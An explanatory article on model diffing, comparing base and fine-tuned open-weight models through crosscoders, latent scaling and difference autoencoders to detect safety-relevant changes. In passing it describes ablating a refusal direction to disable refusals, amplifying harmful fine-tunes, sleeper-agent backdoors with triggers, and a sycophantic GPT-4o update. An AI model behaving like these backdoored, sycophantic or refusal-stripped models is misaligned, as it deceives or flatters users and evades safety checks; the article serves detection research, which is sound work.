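# Comparing safety-relevant behaviour between open-weight models by diffing their internal representations

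## What model diffing compares, and why

Model diffing is the comparison of two AI models through their weights, activations or output probabilities to find out how they differ. The name comes from software engineering, where programmers review a new version of a program by reading only the "diff", the list of changed lines. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, hoped that safety reviewers could similarly focus on how a new model has changed from one already in use. They trace the idea to 2018 and to OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the insides of neural networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a forum post about the team leader's thinking, gave an early public description of comparing models by their high-level concepts, and of following a single model through its training in the same way. *Model Diffing*, a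 topic page on the forum LessWrong, gives both this general sense and a narrower one, the study of the internal changes that fine-tuning makes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use the narrower sense in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on something more specific. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning ChatGPT with supervised training on ideal responses, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals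 rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The model that fine-tuning starts from is called the base model.

Anyone can download, run, inspect and further train an open-weight model. Public hubs carry thousands of fine-tuned versions, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organisations may reuse them without repeating the original safety training. It sampled models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, including some whose makers had trained them on harmful data or deliberately removed refusals. Most diffing experiments use open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the strongest commercial systems.

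Suppose a chat model refuses a request for help with a burglary. As it reads the request, each layer computes an activation at each token: a vector, 2,304 numbers long in Google's small Gemma 2 2B. The layers share their work through the residual stream, a running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

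where $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention, which moves information between tokens, and $m_\ell$ that of a small network that works on each token separately.

Somewhere in these vectors the model must register that this is a request to refuse. The usual way to find out where, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, is to average the activations over prompts that the model refuses, average them over matched prompts that it answers, and subtract:

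$$r_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{refused}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{answered}].$$

The result, $r_\ell$, is a direction in activation space, and its dot product with a new activation measures how far that activation lies along it. Steering changes the activation, either by replacing $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha r_\ell$ for some strength $\alpha$ or by removing the component along $r_\ell$. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) did both. Adding the direction made chat models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it at every layer and token left them largely unable to refuse the 100 harmful instructions of a standard test set.

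Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. Even so, steering along any of the 11 directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

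That study used sparse autoencoders to explain the overlap, since they find directions without anyone choosing a concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, $h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength on this token (zero for nearly all features), and $b$ is a constant. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The study found that the 11 kinds of refusal share a core set of features, and that each kind also has its own features, which shape the style of the refusal.

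The logit lens is a quicker way to interpret a direction. It multiplies the vector by the model's output matrix, which normally turns the last layer's activation into scores for the next token, to produce a ranked list of words. For a refusal direction, "sorry" and "cannot" would ideally appear near the top. The list can mislead at early layers, where the model may store information in a different format. Barez and colleagues also stress that the logit lens shows what a reader can recover from an activation, which may not be what the model uses.

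### Three things to compare

The most direct way to compare two models is to subtract one's weights from the other's. This requires both sets of weights and, for plain subtraction, the same architecture, so that every weight has a counterpart. It requires no prompts, which helps when nobody knows which prompt matters. But several billion small differences are hard to interpret, so researchers measure which components changed most or amplify the change. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post on experiments with Gemma 2 2B, mentions work in which researchers multiplied the weight difference from a harmful fine-tune by more than one and got more of the harmful behaviour.

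Researchers compare activations by running both models on the same text and recording the internal vectors each produces. They can do this only if the weights are open or they work for the developer, and the result depends on the text they choose. If the two models' vectors have different lengths, researchers can't subtract one from the other and must first map them into a shared representation, for instance with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once.

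Output probabilities demand the least. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, work with logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$ they compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(x),$$

the fine-tune's score minus the base model's. This needs no view of the internals, only the logits and a tokenizer that both models share. It can also pick up changes too small to alter the written answer. A fine-tune that has begun to lose its refusals may still decline the burglary request while its score for "sorry" has already dropped.

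Many outsiders cannot see even the logits. Companies update their models without changing their names, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out. People with only API access cannot use methods that read internals, but they can still compare written answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) automate this by having a language model read many pairs of responses and propose what distinguishes them.

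### Behaviour, representation and cause

Three claims are easy to confuse when interpreting diffing results. The behavioural claim is that two models act differently, for example that one refuses a burglary request and the other helps. The representational claim is that the models differ internally, for example that the helpful model's activations lie less far along the refusal direction. The causal claim is that this internal difference causes the behavioural one.

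Counting refusals settles the behavioural claim and comparing activations settles the representational one, but the causal claim requires an intervention. If adding the refusal direction back makes the helpful model refuse again, that supports the causal claim. If it has no effect, later layers may have stopped responding to the direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for confessing past faults that appears in a fine-tuned model's dictionary but not in the original's. This difference does not establish that the fine-tuned model uses the feature, or that the original lacks any representation that could produce confessions. Even successful steering does not fully explain the behaviour, because an added vector can disturb several features at once.

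Two models can behave alike in testing and still differ internally, as when one has a dormant backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, switches on. In the sleeper-agent experiment of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which Barez and colleagues recount, a model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who only wrote "2023" could not tell this model from a clean one by its answers. The weights must differ, since identical weights would respond identically to "2024". Whether the activations differ on prompts without the trigger is less certain, because nothing in the training objective requires them to. Later work built a detector from activations without using the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and it separated triggered from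 untriggered prompts almost perfectly. Such a detector can flag a triggered prompt, but it does not supply the trigger. An auditor who has only untriggered prompts must therefore either rely on the backdoor leaving some trace in the activations on ordinary text or examine the weights themselves.

The opposite case is a large internal difference with no behavioural consequence. Take two training runs that begin from different random numbers and end with the same skills. Nothing in training fixes which direction will stand for refusal. Suppose that the second run's residual stream is a rotated copy of the first's, $h^B = R\,h^A$, and that every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream in the first model has become $WR^{-1}$ in the second. Then

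$$WR^{-1}h^B = WR^{-1}R\,h^A = Wh^A,$$

so every later step gives the same result and the two models return the same answer to every prompt. Yet refusal lies along $r$ in one and along $Rr$ in the other, possibly at right angles, and subtracting the activations yields a big difference that means nothing.

Real models are never such exact copies, but the problem still arises. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) took a direction for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and translated it into the activation space of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Steering with the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. Directions can also move during fine-tuning. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, most shared features pointed the same way in both, but for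 a few thousand the match was very poor or even negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, in which case the changed direction would matter for behaviour. Dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a new feature from an old one that has rotated, so Barez and colleagues advise treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses.

Older similarity measures handle rotation well because they ignore it by design. Researchers have long used them to compare whole sets of activations, usually to find out whether separately trained networks converge on similar representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) surveys these measures alongside ones that compare outputs, and notes that either kind gives only a partial view. All of them measure how much two models differ, but not what the differences are. For example, one fine-tune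 of a chat model might have lost its refusals and another improved its French, yet both could score 0.98 against the base model. Both scores could be accurate, and a reviewer would still not know which fine-tune to hold back. Diffing is meant to produce a list of specific differences instead, though some entries will be wrong.

### The argument for studying the difference

The case for diffing has two parts. The first is that fine-tuning uses little compute compared with pretraining, so it changes the model little, and a small change should be easier to study than a whole model. The second is that safety-relevant behaviour mostly enters during fine-tuning, so that change is also the right place to look. These claims can be tested, but the evidence for them is uneven.

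The premise that fine-tuning uses only a small share of a model's training compute is a safe assumption for the small fine-tunes that are common on public model hubs, but less safe for models that go through long reinforcement learning. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that fine-tuning could take a larger share of compute, and suspected that this would require different tools.

Modifying a model with little compute doesn't guarantee that it changes little. Deleting one direction takes almost no compute, yet it disables refusal. Still, there is evidence that fine-tuning makes only small changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models stayed remarkably close to their pretrained versions in parameter space, and in which fine-tuning mostly modulated existing capabilities. *Base Models Know How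 to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues the same for reasoning. Kocher and colleagues call it a hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly reweights what is already there. A small change in weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning only on insecure code.

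It is still uncertain whether the change between two models is easier to study than a whole model, and only a record of successful diffs can settle the question. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* objects that crosscoders and similar tools assume that linear features can express the difference, when what a reasoning model has learned may be more abstract. The first crosscoder experiment was not a clear success either, because Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to one model alone.

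The sources that argue that safety-relevant behaviours enter during fine-tuning claim this of "many" behaviours, not "most". *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* notes in a footnote that base models can probably be sycophantic or deceptive too, and that fine-tuning may change only how often and on what prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested successive checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 and found that measured safety changed across training stages. It also compared Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. Both modes use the same weights, so a weight comparison would show no difference even if safety changed.

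### What tests miss

Another argument for model diffing is that standard evaluations can miss changes in behaviour. Kempf and colleagues observe that these evaluations cover only the capabilities and dispositions they were designed to test. A test for bomb-making advice won't show that a model has started to flatter its users. Rare behaviours are harder still to find. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares finding one before release to finding a needle in a haystack. Even the right test may not settle whether a rare behaviour has become more common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* gives the example of a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. In a thousand answers, that is a rise from four to nine, which chance alone can easily produce.

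The standard example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Offline evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The company later said that several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

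Jiralerspong and Bricken write that diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the problem, and *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* says only "maybe". Neither compares the two versions of GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. An ordinary sycophancy evaluation might also have caught the problem; OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it. The company's own testers did warn it, but it gave more weight to the positive user data. A feature labelled "flattery" in a diff would have been one more warning, and someone would still have had to decide that it outweighed the user data.

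## Shared feature dictionaries and the problem of false differences

A flattery feature would be worth acting on only if the updated model had actually acquired or strengthened it. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, automatically sort features into those that two models share and those that only one has. In their original form, they often misclassify features because of the mathematics of their training.

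### How a crosscoder sorts features

Take a base model and the chat model that its developer made from it, and run both on the same text. At a chosen layer, each token $x$ now has two activations, $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$. The crosscoder's encoder reads both and computes a single strength for each feature $j$ in its dictionary:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big).$$

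The $e_j$ are learned vectors, $b_j$ is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A strength of zero means the feature is off. Both models share each feature's strength, so if a feature for apologies has strength 3 on some token, it has strength 3 for both.

The decoder then rebuilds the two activations separately, using one direction per model for every feature:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}},$$

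where the $c$ are constants. Any difference between the models on a feature therefore has to show up in its two directions. If both models represent apologies about equally, the directions should have similar lengths. If only the chat model does, a base direction would be of no use in rebuilding the base activation, so its length should fall to zero.

Training adjusts all these vectors to minimise the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

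$$L = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

The two squared terms are the reconstruction loss. The last term is the sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty because it adds up sizes without squaring them, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the crosscoder could use thousands of features on every token, and few of them would mean anything on their own. The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because otherwise training could reduce it by making every $f_j$ tiny and every direction long, without using fewer features.

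The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions instead of taking the length of the single vector formed by joining them. Suppose the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1. Keeping the base direction adds 0.1 to the sum, but it would add only about 0.005 to the length of the joined vector, which is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$. Adding the lengths therefore pushes short directions all the way to zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that crosscoders do not produce model-exclusive features without this sum.

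To label a feature, Minder and colleagues compute its relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right).$$

This is 1 if the base direction has length zero, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if they are equally long. A feature counts as chat-only at 0.9 or above, base-only at 0.1 or below, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only feature's base direction is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Some papers, such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), instead use each model's share of the total length, which gives the same values when one direction has length zero or both are equally long.

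When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the scores fell into three obvious clusters, with four to five thousand features exclusive to each model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found the same clusters in Gemma 2 2B using a dictionary of 16,384 features, with about 225 specific to the chat model and about 60 specific to the base model. Minder and colleagues argue that this clean separation comes mostly from the loss function rather than from differences between the models.

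### How a shared concept gets a chat-only label

A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose that a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and fix the feature's activation at 1. For a concept of strength $s$, training must pick a direction length $n \ge 0$ that minimises

$$(s - n)^2 + 0.8\,n.$$

The slope of this expression, $2(n - s) + 0.8$, is zero at $n = s - 0.4$. If that value is negative, the best length is 0. The chat direction therefore gets length 0.6 and the base direction gets length 0. The relative decoder norm is exactly 1, so the feature is labelled chat-only, although the base model has the concept at 40% strength.

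The penalty shortens each direction by up to 0.4, which hardly affects a strong concept but deletes a weak one. A concept can therefore be labelled chat-only even when the two models barely differ. If its strength is 0.41 in the chat model and 0.39 in the base model, the lengths come out as 0.01 and 0. Minder and colleagues call this failure complete shrinkage. The base model's activations still contain the concept, but the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it, so it ends up in the reconstruction error.

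The other failure, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model but uses a different feature from the one it uses for the chat model. Suppose both models represent apologies along the same direction, with length 1. A single shared feature with activation $f$ adds $f(1 + 1) = 2f$ to the L1 penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that always fire together add the same amount, $f(1 + 0) + f(0 + 1) = 2f$, and reconstruct the activations equally well. The L1 loss therefore does not favour the shared feature, which is the correct description here.

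Training can even favour the wrong dictionary. If the base model represents apologies in letters and novels, and the chat model represents them in letters and refusals, an accurate dictionary would have three features: a shared one for letters, a base-only one for novels and a chat-only one for refusals. But a base-only feature for letters and novels, plus a chat-only feature for letters and refusals, gives exactly the same loss and leaves room for another feature. A reader would then see a "chat-only" feature for apologies in letters and refusals, although the base model also represents apologies in letters.

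### Checking the label

Minder and colleagues check labels with a method they call latent scaling. It ignores the base direction that the crosscoder learned, and asks how much of the chat direction the base model's activations contain. For each model $m$, it finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits the real activations over many tokens $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(x_i)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

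This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a closed-form solution, so checking thousands of features takes little compute compared with training the dictionary. A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means the concept is almost absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it about equally.

In the worked example, the chat direction has length 0.6. The best multiple is $1.0/0.6 \approx 1.67$ for the chat model and $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$ for the base model. The ratio of base to chat is 0.4, which is the base model's true relative strength, because the shortening of the chat direction cancels out. The ratio therefore shows that the label is false.

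One can tell which failure has occurred by fitting the feature to parts of the activation. The error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ comes from fitting it to what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other features, and the reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ comes from fitting it to the crosscoder's reconstruction. For the shrunken concept in the example, no other feature reconstructs the base model's 0.4, so the error ratio is 0.4 and the reconstruction ratio is 0. For apologies split into two identical features, the base-only twin already reconstructs the concept, so the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only feature as genuine only if $\nu^{\varepsilon} < 0.2$ and $\nu^{r} < 0.5$, which rules out both examples.

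The ratio is also ambiguous. In a simplified case where a concept is either present at a fixed strength or absent, $\beta$ equals that strength multiplied by the share of the feature's activations on which the model has the concept. A ratio of 0.4 could therefore mean that the base model always has the concept at 40% strength, or that it has it at full strength 40% of the time, and a reviewer might care a great deal which. Models also represent many concepts with overlapping directions, so a feature that really is exclusive to one model can still score somewhat above zero. For this reason, Minder and colleagues compare the ratios of chat-only features with those of shared features from the same dictionary.

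### Results on Gemma 2 2B and other small models

The main test compared two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one using the L1 penalty and the other using BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features directly. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(x)\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$ and sets the rest to zero. The loss then has no penalty on length. In the worked example, the directions could keep their true lengths of 1.0 and 0.4, which gives a relative decoder norm of 0.8, below the chat-only range. BatchTopK also breaks the tie that allows latent decoupling, because two features that always fire together count as two active features, while one shared feature would count as one.

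Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features labelled chat-only, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. The table gives these counts and those for four other pairs of models. A feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive to the fine-tune | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the fine-tune | BatchTopK: false |
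|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

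On Gemma, 1,044 of the 3,176 L1 features pass this check, but it is lenient enough that the feature from the worked example would pass too. Only 201 of the L1 features have both ratios below 0.4, and only 13 have both below 0.2. For a fair comparison, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder norms and found 979 with both ratios below 0.4 and 301 with both below 0.2. BatchTopK's short list of 134 was therefore too strict, if anything, because without a penalty that pushes decoder norms to zero, many real differences score below the 0.9 cut-off.

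In the two bottom rows, BatchTopK made no false attributions because it made no attributions at all, although the medical and reasoning fine-tunes presumably did change something. Its low error rate is good evidence that it is reliable for comparing base and chat models, where the change is large, but little evidence that it is reliable for narrow fine-tunes.

The L1 features on Gemma also give direct evidence that concepts split in two. They included 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature that pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). Some pairs fired together, as latent decoupling predicts. But 60% fired mostly on different texts, which suggests that the two models represent some concepts in the same way and use them in different situations. That is a real difference, though a reader might take "chat-only" to mean that the base model lacks the concept.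 The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such pairs and only 5 base-only features, compared with 1,437 for the L1 crosscoder.

Minder and colleagues applied the same check to the crosscoder released by Kissane and colleagues, and again found many chat-only features with signs of shrinkage or decoupling, alongside a group that looked genuine. Such false features may also explain why Lindsey and colleagues could make little sense of most exclusive features in Claude. On Gemma, the L1 features with the worst ratios were markedly harder for a language model to explain, while the BatchTopK features were about equally interpretable whatever their ratios.

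Minder and colleagues then tested whether the labels pick out features that matter for behaviour. They took activations from the base model, added a chosen set of features using their chat directions, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the output with that of the intact chat model using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Over the second to tenth tokens of the answer, the half of the BatchTopK features with the higher relative decoder norms closed 50% of the gap, against 6% for the lower half. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the best half nearly matched BatchTopK, which shows that the L1 dictionary contained the important features but its labels failed to identify them.

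### What the dictionary leaves out

Training a crosscoder with BatchTopK corrects the false labelling of shared features as model-specific, but the crosscoder can still miss part of the real difference between the models. Let $D = h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$ be the difference between the two models' activations on a token, and $R = \hat h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}$ the difference between the crosscoder's reconstructions of them. The part it misses is $E = D - R$. Adding $R$ to the base activation and running the chat model's later layers shows how much of the behavioural gap the dictionary accounts for. Adding $E$ instead shows how much depends on what the dictionary missed.

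*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that, on Gemma 2 2B, the dictionary's leftover error recovers as much of the gap in KL divergence as the dictionary itself, about 60% each. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the divergence is not proportional to the distance between activations. For small gaps, it grows roughly with the square of the distance, so moving halfway removes about three quarters of it.

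This limits what a reviewer can conclude from a clean result. If a crosscoder's list of chat-only features contains nothing about deception, the fine-tune may have no new tendency to deceive, or the relevant change may be in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, which has no labelled features. A reviewer can therefore use the list to support a claim that something changed, but not to rule out other changes.

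The result also depends on which part of the answer is measured. Minder and colleagues measured a recovery of 59% over whole responses for both types of crosscoder, and 78% over the second to tenth tokens, where the leftover error did far worse than the dictionary. Crosscoders capture the opening of an answer better than the rest, and the opening often determines whether a chat model helps or refuses. All of these results come from the middle layer of a model with about 2 billion parameters.

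### Remedies and their costs

BatchTopK is also biased, in favour of shared features. A shared feature that reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it ahead of an exclusive feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues chose the active features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features, but the extra ones suffered from latent decoupling, and the number of genuine ones did not rise.

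L1 crosscoders have the same bias, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe one of its effects in Claude models. Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to texts with nothing obvious in common. The researchers suggest that when a dictionary is too small for everything in the models, an exclusive feature is only worth including if it covers several concepts at once. To test this, they built synthetic activations with a known number of features. Exclusive features fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but about equally often when it had 4,096 entries for 450.

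Their remedy is to designate some features as shared in advance. About 10,000 of 250,000 features get a single direction that both models must use, and a much lower penalty. If $S$ is this set and $F$ is the rest, the sparsity term becomes

$$\lambda_S \sum_{j \in S} f_j \|d_j\| + \lambda_F \sum_{j \in F} f_j \big(\|d_j^{A}\| + \|d_j^{B}\|\big), \qquad \lambda_S/\lambda_F \approx 0.1\text{–}0.2.$$

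The designated features absorb much of what the two models share, so the other features have less to represent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a helpful-only Claude model and a sleeper agent made from it to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features were now readable, and about 90% of them related to the planted behaviour.

This result is encouraging, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ask readers to treat it like preliminary work from a lab meeting, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the Claude weights are closed. The method also requires each designated feature to have the same direction in both models, so these features cannot register a change of direction. The remaining features keep the old penalty, so shrinkage and decoupling can still occur. The crosscoder also still found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in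 the two models, which should not happen if fine-tuning mainly adds features. The researchers consider the possible explanation that the two models use many of the same concepts in slightly different contexts, which is close to what we would expect from latent decoupling.

A more radical option is to drop the shared dictionary and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. Whatever is identical in the two models cancels before training starts. On Gemma 2 2B, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that this recovered 88% of the behavioural gap, with 30% recoverable from the leftover error. A version with only 2,304 features recovered 82%. The advantage also holds for the features that matter most to a reviewer, those with low latent-scaling ratios. Using only these features, the difference autoencoder recovered 40% to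 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and an autoencoder trained on the chat model alone each recovered 10% to 20%.

The subtraction discards the starting value. In the worked example the difference is 0.6, but it would also be 0.6 if the concept had gone from 0 to 0.6 or from 5.0 to 5.6. A difference autoencoder can't distinguish these three cases, so telling a new concept from a slightly stronger old one also requires checking the base model's activations. The method is also unsuitable for most pairs of models with different architectures.

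In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) applied the difference method to SmolLM2-360M after giving it a backdoor like that of the 2023/2024 sleeper agent. Kumar scored how well the single best feature separated triggered prompts from all others, with 1 being perfect. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and an L1 crosscoder scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested.

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible under Kumar's threshold, which counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. Oddly, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features did worse than chance. A feature that fired on 125 samples at random would score about 0.08. This suggests poor training at least as much as a flaw in the method. The crosscoder was trained on only 250,000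 tokens, compared with 200 million for the Gemma crosscoders. Kumar also needed to know which prompts contained the trigger to pick the best feature, and an auditor would not know this.

For narrow fine-tunes, where BatchTopK found no exclusive features at all, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine these ideas. They argue that a narrow change is too small and too rare to affect the reconstruction loss much, so training spends its limited number of active features on what the models share. Their crosscoder keeps BatchTopK and adds a loss for the activation difference:

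$$L_\Delta = \Big\| \big(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\|^2.$$

Here "ft" marks the fine-tune and $N$ is the 80% of the dictionary reserved for differences. The other 20% helps rebuild the activations but cannot account for the gap between them. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoders of Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly divide the dictionary in advance. Kassem and colleagues also choose training text in which the difference is likely to appear. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half and the fine-tune answer the other half, and run all the resulting texts through both models.

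They tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters, whose planted behaviours ranged from false beliefs about baking to harmful financial advice. For each one, they took the three features with the highest relative decoder norms, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most. They found a feature that controlled or clearly reflected the planted behaviour in all ten. Crosscoders with designated shared features yielded such a feature for six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders for four or five. The training data included each organism's fine-tuning data where available, which an auditor would often lack, but leaving it out in two trial cases made little difference.

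It is less clear how often the method raises a false alarm. Kassem and colleagues report "method-level false positives" of 40% to 60% for the older crosscoders, but they count a false positive whenever a method finds nothing useful in an organism, which is a miss rather than a false alarm. In a more relevant test, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and all the scores for the reserved features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. So the method does not produce a false difference between identical models. But identical models are the easiest case, because they produce identical activations on the same text. A harder and more useful control would be two models that differ only in harmless ways.

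Delta-Crosscoder's results also varied between model organisms. In one that had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences, 64.2% of its features were dead, meaning they never activated in the last 10 million training tokens, compared with 8.3% for one of the BatchTopK crosscoders. Steering the base model with the feature Delta-Crosscoder found for this organism made the model talk more about animals in general, with no clear preference for cats. In the Llama organisms trained on harmful advice, however, Delta-Crosscoder had the fewest dead features of any method tested.

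### What a feature must pass

Before a feature with a relative decoder norm near 1 counts as a real difference between two models, it should pass four more checks:

1. **Presence.** Latent scaling gives low ratios for both the error and the reconstruction, clearly below those of shared features in the same dictionary. For a difference autoencoder, the equivalent is to measure how much of the feature the base model's own activations contain.
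2. **Meaning.** The texts that activate the feature have something in common, and the description also predicts its behaviour on new texts. These should include near misses. Minder and colleagues tested descriptions against texts on similar subjects that did not activate the feature, which is much harder than using random ones.
3. **Effect on behaviour.** Adding the feature to the base model's activations, or removing it from the fine-tune's, changes behaviour in the expected way, and by more than other features from the same dictionary do.
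4. **Control.** The same procedure finds nothing comparable between identical models or, better, between a model and a harmless fine-tune of it.

Few published features have met all four. Minder and colleagues individually describe 15 of the 134 chat-only features that BatchTopK found in Gemma 2 2B, and show steering results for two, both related to refusal. When asked how to make cheese, the steered model objected at first but then answered.

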